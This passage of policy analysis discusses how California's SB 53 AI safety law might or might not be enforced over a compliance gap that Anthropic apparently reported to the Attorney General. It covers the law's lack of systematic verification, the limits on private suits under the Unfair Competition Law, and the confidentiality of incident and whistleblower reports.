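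Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticised California's law for having no systematic way to verify that companies comply, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. None of these could have led to enforcement while nobody knew about the fault, but the Attorney General has had Anthropic's own account of it since August.

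Private lawsuits are less likely. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will use California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce a different AI statute. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation in cases brought by public officials. It is uncertain whether private plaintiffs could use it to enforce SB 53, because SB 53 reserves its own penalty for the Attorney General. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law would also have to show that they lost money or property, and it is hard to see who lost either because of the gap.

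An inquiry could be under way without the public knowing. Incident reports under SB 53 and reports from whistleblowers are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but the summary will be anonymised, and the gap does not appear to qualify as such an incident.
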